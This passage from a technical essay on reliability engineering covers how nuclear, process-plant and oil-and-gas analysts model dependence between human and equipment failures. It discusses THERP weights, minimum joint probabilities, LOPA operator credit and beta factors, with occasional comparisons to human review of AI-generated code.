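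The rule originally applied to much smaller units of work. Whaley and Kelly (2012) explain in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* that THERP treats dependence as normal between small steps, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, and analysts have to justify independence. Analysts now use the same formulas for whole actions made up of many such steps. At this level, Whaley and Kelly reverse the burden of proof for users of SPAR-H, a simplified method. Analysts must still ask whether two failures are linked, but they need a compelling reason to say that they are.

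They argue on psychological grounds that if an operator turns the wrong switch by accident but understands the situation, the next action is no more likely to fail. An operator who has misunderstood the situation will probably keep making errors until new information corrects the misunderstanding. A long interval or a change of crew may help, but neither guarantees independence, because people can explain away new information and the same wrong idea can pass from one crew to the next through a shared organisational culture.

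Some simulator evidence suggests that THERP's levels can be too pessimistic for whole actions. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes an international study that compared analysts' predictions with the performance of operating crews. In one loss-of-feedwater scenario, some crews failed to start feed and bleed before the steam generators dried out, but all of those crews then started it in time to prevent core damage. By then they had had more time to think, had realized from the flat readings that their water-level indicators were unreliable, and were no longer dealing with the feedwater pumps. Most analysts had used a THERP-type model, and most of their estimates for the second action were above the confidence limits of the observed results. He and colleagues caution that this was a special case that risk assessments do not typically include.

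The crews recovered because they got new information from the plant, but an engineer who reads an AI's draft once gets nothing comparable. Whaley and Kelly's compelling reasons for dependence include missing or misleading feedback, masked symptoms and an incorrect understanding of the situation. A silent failure in generated code can produce all of these, especially when the draft influences how the engineer reads the code. So even an analyst who presumed independence would probably have to assign some dependence to this kind of review.

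Newer guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), has the analyst work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action, rather than start from either presumption. The first failure may leave less time, create extra tasks, tie up staff or equipment that both actions need, or cause the crew to misunderstand the state of the plant. If the failures are neither independent nor completely dependent, the analyst raises the probability of the second failure for specific reasons that another analyst can check. The method covers only increases, because current practice gives no credit for a success that makes later failures less likely.

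A strict rule also helps only with the combinations of errors to which analysts apply it. A 2015 survey by He and colleagues covered 16 nuclear plants and technical organisations. All but one modelled dependence between operator errors made after an accident had begun, but only one modelled dependence between those errors and earlier ones, such as maintenance mistakes. A model can therefore be pessimistic about the pairs that analysts examine while treating all others as independent.

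### What the weights are based on

According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for the weights 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park propose a way to estimate a from experiments. Suppose that w participants fail the first of two tasks and that m of these also fail the second. The observed value of c is then m/w. Setting this equal to a + (1 − a)q and solving for a gives

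a = (m − wq) / (w(1 − q)).

If the result is negative, they set a to zero.

Yang and Park applied the formula to student operators who raised a reactor's power from 2 to 50 percent on a simplified simulator. Professional operators rarely made errors on it, so their data were of little use. They tabulate eight pairs of actions as examples, with 12 to 16 trials for each pair. The estimates of a are roughly 20, 25, 33, 50, 53, 53, 100 and 100 percent. All eight are above the weight for moderate dependence, about 14 percent.

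These values are not typical, because the table includes only pairs that failed together at least once. A pair that never failed together would have scored zero. The small number of trials also limits how low a tabulated pair can score. No first action failed in more than about a third of the trials, or roughly five out of 15, so even a single joint failure gives a value of at least about 20 percent, and the table could not have shown a true dependence of 5 percent.

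The individual estimates are also very uncertain. One of the two values of 100 percent comes from a single participant, who failed the first action and then the second. The lowest value comes from five failures of the first action, one of which was followed by a failure of the second. The 95 percent confidence interval for c in that case runs from below 1 percent to about 72 percent.

The value of q is another problem. Yang and Park assumed q = 0.001, the standard SPAR-H figure, because any rate measured in the experiment would already include the effects of earlier errors. But the students failed the first actions in 6 to 33 percent of trials, so 0.001 is probably far too low for them. If they would have failed the second action 20 percent of the time even without an earlier error, the estimate of 20 percent would drop to zero. Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary and list the assumed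 q among its limitations.

Yang and Park also looked for features that predict dependence. The estimated degree of dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, but 28 points higher when they involved different cognitive activities. Yang and Park suggest that pairs with different cognitive activities may be successive phases of one task, such as diagnosing a problem and then carrying out the response. If this is right, it weakens the argument that a reviewer fails independently of an author because reviewing is a different activity from writing.

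The formula itself could be useful for human review. Ghanem's procedure would supply c and q for the chemical plant, from which the formula would give a degree of dependence for this AI and this engineer, instead of one taken from a 1983 handbook or from students at a simulator.

### A minimum joint probability

Even after considering dependence, an analyst can calculate an extremely low joint probability for several human failures. Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues (2005), in *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, suggest that the combined probability of all the human failures in one sequence should not be below about one in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. They reason that analysts can seldom rule out causes missing from their models, such as a heart attack.

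If three actions each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, their joint probability is one in a million. The minimum raises it to one in 100,000. A fourth action of the same kind would lower the product to one in 100 million, but the model would still use one in 100,000. The minimum has no effect on two such actions, whose product is already one in 10,000, or on the three actions at low dependence, whose joint probability is 3.5 in 100,000. It mainly matters for long chains in which the analyst has argued for independence. Even then, it raises the probability far less than complete dependence would, which for the three actions gives one in 100.

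Other authorities use similar figures. According to He and colleagues, a Swiss minimum is one in 100,000, or one in a million if an emergency response team supports the operators. A British approach sets the minimum at one in 10,000 for a single operator and one in 100,000 for a team, with lower values for accidents that unfold over many hours.

The THERP handbook also has thresholds at which analysts should reconsider the assumed level of dependence. The threshold is a joint probability of one in a million when one person checks another's work, and one in 100,000 when one person performs both tasks. An analyst who reconsiders may keep the original figure. EPRI suspects that Kolaczkowski and colleagues also meant their figure as a prompt to reconsider, although analysts have often treated it as an absolute limit.

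EPRI's own guide proposes different values for different circumstances.

| Situation | Lowest value |
|---|---|
| One simple task, under time pressure or with possible distractions | 1 in 10,000 |
| One simple, familiar task, with significant time and no distractions | 1 in 100,000 |
| One simple, familiar task, with very ample time and many indications that it is needed | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Several human failures with low dependence | 1 in 100,000 |
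| Several human failures with very low dependence | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Several independent human failures | No minimum |

The value of one in 10,000 therefore applies only to single functions. Dependence counts as low only if the plant has changed enough by the time of the second action to show that the first response did not work. The crew must also have clear procedures for what to do next, and a separate crew member must be watching for the need to do it. If there is an alarm as well, dependence is very low, so adding the alarm lowers the minimum by a factor of ten. Failures count as independent if they concern different safety functions, are separated in time and have a successful action between them, which shows that the crew had regained a correct understanding of the situation.

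EPRI based these numbers on judgement. It set the value for tasks under time pressure somewhat below the typical failure probability of the equipment involved, and chose one in a million for failures that it considered almost inconceivable. The guide also reviews earlier limits and finds that none is based on objective evidence. Such evidence is hard to get because the minimum accounts for causes that nobody has identified, and no model can give their probability.

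Practice varied accordingly among the six American utilities that answered EPRI's survey. Some applied no minimum to combinations of failures, and others used minimums between one in 100,000 and one in two million. One utility answered separately for two plants, and used a minimum of one in a million at one plant and one in 100,000 at the other for actions needed within 12 hours.

### The case against the minimum, and for it

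EPRI's researchers came to see a blanket minimum as a problem because it can distort the ranking of risks, as Presley and colleagues describe. An accident that gives the crew two or three chances to recover may end up with the same human failure probability as one that gives them four or five. Plants use these rankings to decide what to train for, so a distorted ranking can lead them to prioritize the wrong training.

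Applying the minimum to each combination of failures can also count one cause several times. Presley and colleagues imagine two combinations, each with three failures, that have two failures in common. The analyst raises the probability of each combination to the minimum of one in 100,000, and the model adds them to get two in 100,000. But if the minimum represents the chance of a heart attack that would cause both combinations, the total should be one in 100,000. With hundreds of overlapping combinations, the overestimate could be large.

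In some plant models, the minimum also makes the calculation take much longer, even if the final risk hardly changes, because the software keeps combinations it would otherwise have dropped. An analyst who finds that a wrong diagnosis dominates the risk can recommend a clearer alarm, but the minimum doesn't identify a specific cause to address.

EPRI reports that a minimum joint probability of one in 100,000 had moved some findings in the regulator's oversight programme from very low risk to "white", the next grade up. This was especially a problem for events during shutdown, when safety often depends on operator action.

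Presley and colleagues also give three reasons for keeping a minimum. It stops important sequences from being dropped at the cut-off. It protects against poor analysis, since the quality of dependence assessments varies widely across the industry. It also allows for influences that the models leave out, such as a weak safety culture or an injured crew member. A review of 35 operating events supports the third reason. Most of the events involved between six and 12 small failures, none of them significant alone. The most common problems, which risk models largely omit, included poor command and control, inadequate maintenance and known faults that nobody had fixed.

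That is good evidence that a joint probability of one in 100 million is not credible, but it doesn't show whether the minimum should be one in 100,000 or one in a million. Presley and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure has a particular technical basis and that both are convenient because they match common decision thresholds.

They recommend leaving the minimum out of the main calculation and applying it in a separate test. If the minimum does not change the decision, the analyst records the result and stops. If it does, the analyst finds the sequences responsible and describes in detail how the crew would respond and what would keep one error from leading to the next. This keeps an arbitrary number from determining the decision, but the description can also be too optimistic, and the regulator has no fixed rule for judging it.

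The minimum would often have no effect on estimates for human review. At the chemical plant, even the product estimate of 0.0005 is 50 times the minimum of one in 100,000. In the earlier example, the product of the three engineers' miss rates is 0.000125, also above the minimum. Multiplying by the AI error rate gives one in 800,000, but the nuclear rule covers only human failures. If the owner counted the AI's error as one of the failures, the rule would raise the result eightfold, to one in 100,000.

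### Looking for shared causes

In 2025 EPRI published the final version of a different method, Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms. Analysts start by looking for realistic causes that could defeat several actions at once, rather than listing thousands of combinations and assigning a dependence level to each.

Thornsbury and colleagues group actions either by the safety function they serve, such as removing heat from the core, or by the support system they involve, such as the cooling water that several other systems need. Actions grouped by support system often share procedures. For each group, the analyst must be able to write a short account of one failure, usually of understanding, that would defeat every action in it. The groups must also be independent of one another, so the analyst separates actions that have, for example, a change of crew or a successful action between them, and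 merges groups whose accounts overlap.

Each group then gets an event of its own in the model, much as analysts treat common-cause failures of redundant equipment. An action fails if its own cause occurs, if the group's shared cause occurs, or if some unidentified cause occurs. Suppose three actions each fail once in 100 attempts from their own causes, the shared cause has a probability of 0.0005 and the unidentified cause one of 0.00001. The probability that all three fail is then approximately

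0.000001 + 0.0005 + 0.00001 = 0.000511.

Almost all of this joint probability comes from the shared cause, so the plant should work on that. The joint probability is about one-twentieth of what complete dependence would give and about 50 times the minimum alone.

If the probabilities of a thinking error for the actions in the group differ by no more than about a factor of ten, the analyst can use the lowest as the probability of the shared cause. This gives the Fréchet maximum for the thinking errors. Otherwise, the analyst assesses the probability of the shared cause directly, with the same method used for the individual actions.

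When the direct assessment gives a negligible result, the analyst adds the possibility that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem altogether. Thornsbury and colleagues recommend a probability of 0.00005 for this if the crew has more than an hour to recover, and 0.0005 if it has less. To get the lower value, they took the 0.00001 in EPRI's 2010 guide, which was a judgement, and multiplied it by five because of the large uncertainty. The higher value is ten times the lower one because the emergency team and extra staff, whom analysts credit with a tenfold reduction, may not arrive within an hour.

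Thornsbury and colleagues give an example of seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps, all needed within 30 minutes. The probabilities of a thinking error range from 0.00014 to 0.027. That range is much wider than a factor of ten, so the lowest value is not used. Under the direct assessment, none of the usual shared causes is credible, because there are several alarms and several routes through the procedures. That leaves the wrong-problem value of 0.0005. Thornsbury and colleagues mention a similar real event, a fire at the H.B. Robinson plant in which the cooling of these seals was overlooked.

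*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology* (Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the older approach, THERP. For combinations of the same seven actions, THERP's rules give joint probabilities between 0.000465 and 0.017, while the new method gives 0.0005 for every combination. THERP is about as pessimistic as the new method at the low end of its range and 34 times more pessimistic at the high end. No data on actual joint failures show which method is more accurate.

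The method also keeps a minimum joint probability through the unidentified cause, which analysts attach to almost all the operator actions that follow the start of an accident. They model it as a single event, so the same cause, such as a heart attack, is no longer counted several times. This removes one of the main objections to the old minimum, although analysts still set the event's probability by judgement.

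To apply the method to the chemical plant, the owner would have to name the causes that could make both the AI and the engineer fail. An obvious one is the wrong pressure limit in the specification from the earlier example. If this affected one change in 2,000, it would add 0.0005 to the product estimate of 0.0005 for all other errors, doubling the joint failure probability to 0.001. The owner could then have someone check the specification against the plant itself. Assuming a level of dependence or a minimum joint probability would not have identified this check. But the total would be a bound only if the list of shared causes were complete, and AI systems have a much shorter accident record from which to compile one.

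Completeness is an open question for reactors too. Thornsbury and colleagues report that a peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws in the method, but the reviewers asked for more documentation of the technical basis for its new part, identifying the groups. They also asked for more testing on external hazards such as earthquakes. Gunter and colleagues count 11 findings in all, which EPRI is working to resolve while two utilities try the method.

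## Process plants: a fixed limit on credit for operator action

Chemical and oil companies also rely on operators to stop accidents, but they usually analyse the risk with a quicker method than nuclear plants do. In *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), the analyst estimates how often an initiating event happens, such as the failure of a control loop. The analyst then multiplies this frequency by each safeguard's *probability of failure on demand*, the probability that the safeguard does not work when it is needed. In an example from King (2015), in *LOPA*, the initiating event happens 0.1 times a year, three safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and a further condition for harm, such as ignition, holds half the time. The accident frequency is then

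0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00005 per year,

or once in 20,000 years. The analyst repeats this for every other initiating event, adds up the results and compares the total with the company's target.

Because this estimate is a product, LOPA counts a safeguard only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other safeguards. LOPA also usually limits the credit for an operator's response to an alarm to a factor of 10, which means a probability of failure on demand no lower than 0.1.

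### How much credit an operator can get

According to guidance on control systems from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysts typically assume a probability of 0.1 that the operator of a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on demand. A company that takes exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training, and keeps these under review, may achieve 0.01, but no better. Beedle (2020), a process safety consultant, writes in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* that in his experience it is often hard to defend a human error probability much below 0.01, even with a numerical method for estimating it.

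According to HSE, if a company claims a factor of more than 10, the alarm and the operator form a safety-related system, which needs a safety integrity level (SIL) of 1 or 2. SIL 1 corresponds to a probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.1, and SIL 2 to between 0.001 and 0.01. Each level has requirements for design, testing and maintenance. HSE's guide for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, uses the same limit of 10 and puts alarms with larger claims in the same category as automatic trips.

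The stricter treatment makes sense because the claim covers the equipment as well as the person. A factor of 50 would be true only if the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together failed less than once in 50 demands. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013), a conference paper, calculates that the equipment alone has a probability of failure on demand of 0.045 in an ordinary control system and 0.024 in one built to a SIL standard, so the total would exceed 0.01 even if the operator never made a mistake. If the operator's failure probability were 0.01, HSE's best figure, the totals would be about 0.055 and 0.034, which are factors of 18 and 30.

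*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some analysts give alarms no credit, while others claim a risk reduction factor of more than 10. It recommends assuming a probability of failure of at least 0.5 if nobody has shown that the plant's alarm system performs acceptably. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, also mention companies that give operators no credit, partly because human error rates are hard to measure at a site. Two companies could therefore differ by a factor of more than 10 in the credit they give the same alarm and operator.

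### One alarm and two initiating causes

Beedle gives the example of a vessel that can burst if it overfills with liquid hydrocarbon. He considers two causes. In cause A, the automatic level control fails, which he expects 0.1 times a year. In cause B, an operator makes an error while filling the vessel manually. This happens 0.2 times a year, because there are two start-ups a year, each with a 0.1 chance of error. A high-level alarm should warn the operator in time to stop the filling.

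| | Cause A: level control fails | Cause B: operator error at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Alarm and operator response fail | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pressure control fails | 1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Someone is nearby | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fatal accidents per year | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

The alarm gets a factor of 10 for cause B and no credit for cause A. In cause A, the failure that starts the overfilling can also keep the alarm from sounding, because the alarm is part of the level control loop. Even a perfect operator would then have no alarm to respond to. In cause B the loop still measures the level correctly, so Beedle treats the alarm as independent.

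The two causes together produce 0.00012 fatal accidents a year, against a company target of 0.000001. To meet the target, the plant needs an automatic trip that fails on no more than 0.83 percent of demands, which is SIL 2. If an analyst had entered 0.1 for the alarm under both causes, the total would have been 0.00003, and a SIL 1 trip with a failure probability of 3.3 percent would have seemed good enough. If the alarm is in fact useless under cause A, the plant's fatal accident rate with that trip would have been four times the target.

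A failure like cause A contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' report on the accident, says that the gauge on a petrol tank stuck at 3:05 in the morning while the tank was filling. The level shown in the control room stopped rising, and the gauge's three alarms could not sound because they depended on the same reading. The staff were used to relying on alarms, so the supervisor had no warning. Two and a half hours later, petrol began to spill from the roof. A separate switch should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in place. The explosion injured more than 40 people. When the gauge stuck, an operator who relied on its alarms had a conditional miss probability of 1, so crediting that operator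 with 0.1 would have been optimistic by a factor of ten.

With cause B, the person who made the error at start-up may also be the one who has to answer the alarm. Bridges, Dowell and Massello would give no credit in that case (*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, 2026). They argue that whatever caused the first error, such as fatigue, distraction or faulty instructions, may still be present when the alarm sounds. Bridges and Clark extend the rule to everyone in the same work group, including supervisors, because colleagues quickly come to trust one another. They normally allow an exception if enough time or distance separates the two actions, or if the alarm keeps repeating.

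If the alarm gets no credit for cause B either, that cause contributes 0.0002 fatal accidents a year instead of 0.00002. The total rises to 0.0003, so the trip must fail on no more than 0.33 percent of demands. Beedle's figure of 0.1 is therefore safe only if someone suitably independent answers the alarm, or if one of the exceptions applies.

### Why the limit is not a bound on dependence

The limit of 0.1 guards against human unreliability in general. If an operator fails on one demand in 50 and the failure is independent of the initiating event, entering 0.1 overstates the risk by a factor of five. That margin can also cover a small amount of dependence. In the formula used by nuclear analysts, c = a + (1 − a)q, an operator with q = 0.02 reaches c = 0.1 when the degree of dependence, a, is about 0.08. With q = 0.05, c reaches 0.1 at a = 0.053, very close to THERP's low level, and with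 q = 0.1 there is no margin.

At THERP's moderate level of dependence, a is 0.14. Since c is never smaller than a, 0.1 is optimistic at moderate or higher dependence, however reliable the operator is. For an operator with q = 0.1, it is too low by a factor of 2.3 at moderate dependence, 5.5 at high dependence and 10 at complete dependence.

The analyst therefore has to establish independence before applying the limit. In LOPA, independence is a yes-or-no decision, without THERP's intermediate levels of dependence. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) state in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that analysts cannot use LOPA if the safeguards are not independent. The analyst then needs an event tree or a fault tree, which can represent shared causes explicitly.

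Beedle thinks analysts often apply the independence rule too strictly. Under cause A, the vessel's pressure control gets no credit because it runs on the same control system as the level control. But he argues that a failure of the whole system would probably shut down most of the plant, including the flow into the vessel. If the two controllers use separate input and output cards, a fault that disables only those two is extremely unlikely. Crediting the pressure control with a factor of 10 would cut the total to 0.00003 a year and reduce the required trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

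Wrongly crediting the alarm under cause A gave the same total, because both credits enter the calculation as 0.1 in place of 1. The total therefore cannot be used to tell the two cases apart. The credit for pressure control rests on an argument about separate hardware, whereas the alarm relies on the loop that has failed. An analyst can only see this by tracing how the equipment is connected.

### Where the figure of 0.1 came from

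The limit of 0.1 comes partly from rounding. Bridges and Clark expect an operator to fail on about 5 percent of alarms when every human factor, from training to fatigue, is as good as it can be. Analysts normally round this 0.05 up to 0.1 because LOPA works in powers of ten.

The 5 percent is based on estimates for nuclear control rooms by Alan Swain, the main author of the THERP handbook. As Bridges and colleagues summarise them, operators have a 90 percent chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they have at least 10 minutes, and 99 percent if they have 40. The corresponding failure probabilities, 0.1 and 0.01, match HSE's two figures. But Bridges and Clark point out that Swain's estimates assume no other alarms are sounding. They also point out that nuclear control rooms always have several operators who could respond; many chemical plants have fewer.

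Using 0.1 may also spare an analyst a time-consuming study of the task. Beedle cites British guidance for assessing the safety reports of major hazard sites, under which generic human error probabilities are unacceptable unless the company has adapted them to local circumstances or they are at least 0.1. When used for this reason, 0.1 is a value that assessors will accept without further evidence, not a measured error rate.

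Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies in which operators had to respond correctly to one of 12 alarms before it was too late. The operators succeeded in all 98 drills. But no alarm had more than 12 drills, and some had only five. For an alarm with five drills and no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure probability is 0.45. Showing with the same confidence that the probability for one alarm is below 0.1 would take 29 drills without a failure.

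Pooling all 98 drills gives an upper limit of about 3 percent. The companies consider this kind of pooling reasonable because operators respond to similar alarms in similar ways. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling error rates from drills to allow for the stress of a real event, which would raise the limit to 6 percent, still below 0.1. The drills therefore support 0.1 for the response itself, but they did not test whether operators would notice the alarm, because the tester handed each operator a card describing it. Nothing else had gone wrong at the time, either. Like a test with planted errors, the drills measured q and could not show how much higher c might be after a real initiating failure.

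A formula in the same paper gives less reassuring results. It starts from the lowest possible error rate, 0.0008, and adjusts it for how often the operator practises. If the operator practises once a year and everything else is in good order, the result is 0.022. The analyst then multiplies by 20 if the written procedures are no more than 75 percent accurate, and by 2 if the operator is slightly tired. Bridges and colleagues describe both conditions as normal in the process industry. Together they raise the failure probability to 0.88, so the operator would get no credit.

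The multipliers come partly from SPAR-H and partly from the consultants' own data, so 0.88 is a rough judgement. But Bridges and colleagues say that a failure rate of one in ten, "or a little better", is about the lowest anyone has observed for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm. On that view, 0.1 describes a well-run plant, and it would be conservative for an ordinary plant only if that plant had the good procedures and rested operators on which the figure depends.

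### How analysts misuse the figure

King describes analysts who look up an alarm's identification number and enter 0.1 with little further thought. In one case, the alarm was for high temperature in a fuel gas supply. The alarm manual listed several checks but no action that would stop the temperature from rising. It also described the consequences of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial, although the risk assessment allowed for up to 16 deaths. The operator would have had only a few minutes to act. King concludes that 1.0 would have been more reasonable than 0.1.

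*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that fuel storage companies had submitted to HSE after Buncefield. The studies usually took the value of 0.1 for the operator's response from an international standard, without justifying it for the site. Many failed to show that their safeguards were independent. One study listed failure of the tank gauge as an initiating event and then claimed credit for the same gauge's alarms, which is the mistake Beedle avoids under cause A.

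Five of the 15 studies multiplied the failure probabilities of two alarm layers, each set at 0.19. This figure combines a 0.1 chance that the equipment fails with a 0.1 chance that the operator does. The product is 0.036, but if both layers fail for the same reason, the true probability could be as high as 0.19, more than five times the product. King recommends counting only one alarm if the same person in the same control room answers both.

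Analysts can also make an initiating event look too rare by splitting it into several human errors. In one study reviewed by Chambers and colleagues, a ship carries more fuel than its documents state (probability 0.001), an outside inspector gets the amount wrong (0.001) and the tank operator does not notice the problem during the transfer (0.1). With 14 deliveries of ethanol a year, the calculated frequency is about once in 700,000 years. The product of the three probabilities is one in ten million, a hundredth of the minimum joint probability that many nuclear analysts would apply.

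William Bridges and Arthur Dowell, two of the method's originators, criticise this kind of use in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. They were principal authors of the first LOPA textbook, published in 2001, and now work for a firm that advises companies on the method. This gives them a commercial interest in persuading companies that LOPA requires expertise, although they also tell clients to use it far less. They expected analysts to apply it to 1 to 5 percent of accident scenarios, but some clients insist on applying it to all of them.

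The originators complain mainly that users pick failure probabilities from a list without checking that their own equipment and operators achieve them. Most of the companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. Some analysts also count the same operator twice, or count two people from the same team. The originators blame this partly on unclear writing in their own textbook. They say that users break the independence rule only occasionally. Chambers and colleagues found more widespread problems, but they looked at a small sample of studies of one type of accident, and a study that fails to show independence may still be right to assume it.

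Even safeguards with no shared equipment or staff can be unreliable for the same reason. Bridges and colleagues estimate that each number in a LOPA calculation could be ten times too high or too low. They do not expect these errors to cancel, because the same managers oversee both equipment maintenance and operator training. A plant that neglects one may well neglect the other, so several of its estimated failure probabilities could be too low at once.

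LOPA's originators consider any calculated frequency below one in 10,000 a year meaningless, because mistakes by the same operations and maintenance staff probably outweigh everything else at that level. Beedle's vessel reaches about that frequency before the plant adds the automatic trip. The vessel's target is a hundred times lower, so by their standard a LOPA calculation could not show that the vessel meets it, however much credit the operator gets.

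## Redundant equipment: the beta factor and its minimum values

A plant that cannot claim enough credit for its operators usually adds automatic equipment, often in pairs, so that the safeguard still works if one component fails. Two identical pressure sensors, for example, might each be able to trigger a shutdown. But dirt can plug the pipe connection they share, or a technician can calibrate both wrongly on the same day. When one cause makes two or more safeguards fail, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

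Analysts can model such causes one by one if they have data on them. For the rest, they usually use the *beta factor* (β), the assumed fraction of a component's failures whose cause also fails its partner. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the method to K.N. Fleming in 1975 and call it perhaps the most common approach across industries.

### Two identical components

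Suppose each of two identical components fails with probability p. A shared cause, which has probability βp, makes both of them fail. Each component also fails from causes of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and these failures are independent, so the probability that both components fail this way is the square of that figure. Adding the two terms gives

joint failure probability ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

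With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is 0.00009. The joint failure probability is therefore about 0.0006, compared with 0.0001 under independence. Once one component has failed, the other fails with probability 0.059. This is almost exactly the value for low dependence in THERP, because β plays the same role as THERP's weight a.

The shared cause now accounts for 85 percent of the total failure probability, so more redundancy helps little. A third identical component would reduce the independent term to less than one in a million, but the total would still be 0.0005 because the shared cause disables all three. With β still at 0.05, making each component ten times as reliable would make the pair only about twelve times as reliable, compared with 100 times if failures were independent. Halving β cuts the joint failure probability by about 40 percent and may require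 only a second pipe connection and a different technician for each sensor.

In practice, a sensor can fail unnoticed at any time between two tests, so engineers average over the test interval. For a pair in which either component is enough, Rausand and Lundteigen give

average failure probability ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2,

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test and τ is the time between tests. If λτ = 0.02, each component is out of action 1 percent of the time on average, and the result for β = 0.05 is 0.00062. This is slightly more than before because both components are more likely to be out of action late in the interval. If the system instead has three components and needs two of them to work, the first term triples, but the second is still 0.0005.

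The second term stays the same because the model treats every shared cause as disabling all the components. For larger groups this assumption can be too pessimistic, so some engineers multiply β by a factor that depends on the arrangement. IGEM (2010), a safety guide from Britain's Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers, has included a table of these factors since a 2015 amendment. The factor is 0.4 if any one of three components is enough, 0.1 if any one of six is enough, and 2 if two of three have to work. With the factor of 0.4, a third component would lower the shared-cause term from 0.0005 to 0.0002. But the institution says that the values for these arrangements "are not based on any empirical data" and probably never will be, so nearly all of the third component's calculated benefit is conjecture.

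### How a checklist becomes a value of β

A pair of sensors may run for decades without failing together, so its owner seldom has the data to estimate β directly. Many engineers use a checklist instead. The best known is in the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2000), usually called IEC 61508. Annex D of Part 6 offers an optional method for hardware.

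As Rausand and Lundteigen describe it, the method has 37 questions. Twenty concern physical design, such as whether the components are separate and use different technologies. The others cover procedures and training, the environment, and the analysis of past failures. Each "yes" adds points, and a table converts the total into a value of β. Equipment that tests itself can receive extra points, but only for the failures its tests detect.

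| Equipment | β with the best score | β with the worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Logic solvers, which decide whether to act | 0.5% | 5% |
| Sensors and final elements, such as valves | 1% | 10% |

However good the answers are, β cannot fall below 0.5 percent for logic solvers or 1 percent for sensors. For two sensors with p = 0.01, the lowest β gives a joint failure probability of 0.0002, twice what it would be if the sensors failed independently. With p = 0.001, the joint probability is 11 times the independent figure, so the minimum matters most for very reliable components. Because of the minimum, a second sensor can reduce the risk by at most a factor of 100, and a second logic solver by at most a factor of 200. With the worst scores, these limits are 10 and 20.

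The method draws on a checklist that R.A. Humphreys published in 1987. The checklist grades eight factors, from separation to safety culture, and gives a β of 30 percent if every grade is the worst and 0.1 percent if every grade is the best. Its lowest value is a tenth of the IEC minimum for sensors. Humphreys's weights came from the judgement of reliability engineers, so the difference between the two minimums does not reflect any measurement.

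Rausand and Lundteigen list several criticisms of the IEC version. Even designers find some questions ambiguous, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated". The scores seem somewhat arbitrary, and the standard does not explain them. The checklist heavily credits diversity, although some industries avoid it because maintaining two kinds of equipment makes mistakes more likely. A plant can improve its answers to a few questions without changing β, so β provides no incentive for small improvements.

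### Field data from oil and gas installations

The checklist values can be compared with actual failures. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum installations. They discussed the failures with operating staff, decided which ones shared a root cause, and suggested new average values of β to replace those in a 2013 industry handbook.

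| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | New β | 2013 β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

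The new values are two to four times the old ones, which Hauge and colleagues say generally came from expert judgement and nuclear data. All the new values are higher than 10 percent, the IEC table's value for sensors and valves with the worst possible score. With β = 0.15 and p = 0.01, the probability that two sensors fail together is about 0.0016, eight times the probability at the IEC minimum of 1 percent.

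The raw shares are higher still than the suggested values of β. Common-cause events account for 211 of the 795 failures in the table, or 27 percent. But that count includes any valve failure that shares a cause with another in its group, even if the valve's own partner was working normally. This would explain why the suggested values are lower.

These are averages over installations that differed greatly. Some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had an excessive share. A well-run plant could have a true β of 1 percent, but its operators would need their own evidence to claim it. The IEC minimum stops analysts from claiming even lower values, but it is not a conservative estimate for a typical installation. Hauge and colleagues offer a more cautious procedure, which starts from the measured average for each type of equipment and adjusts it with a checklist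 of causes and defences.

### A longer checklist

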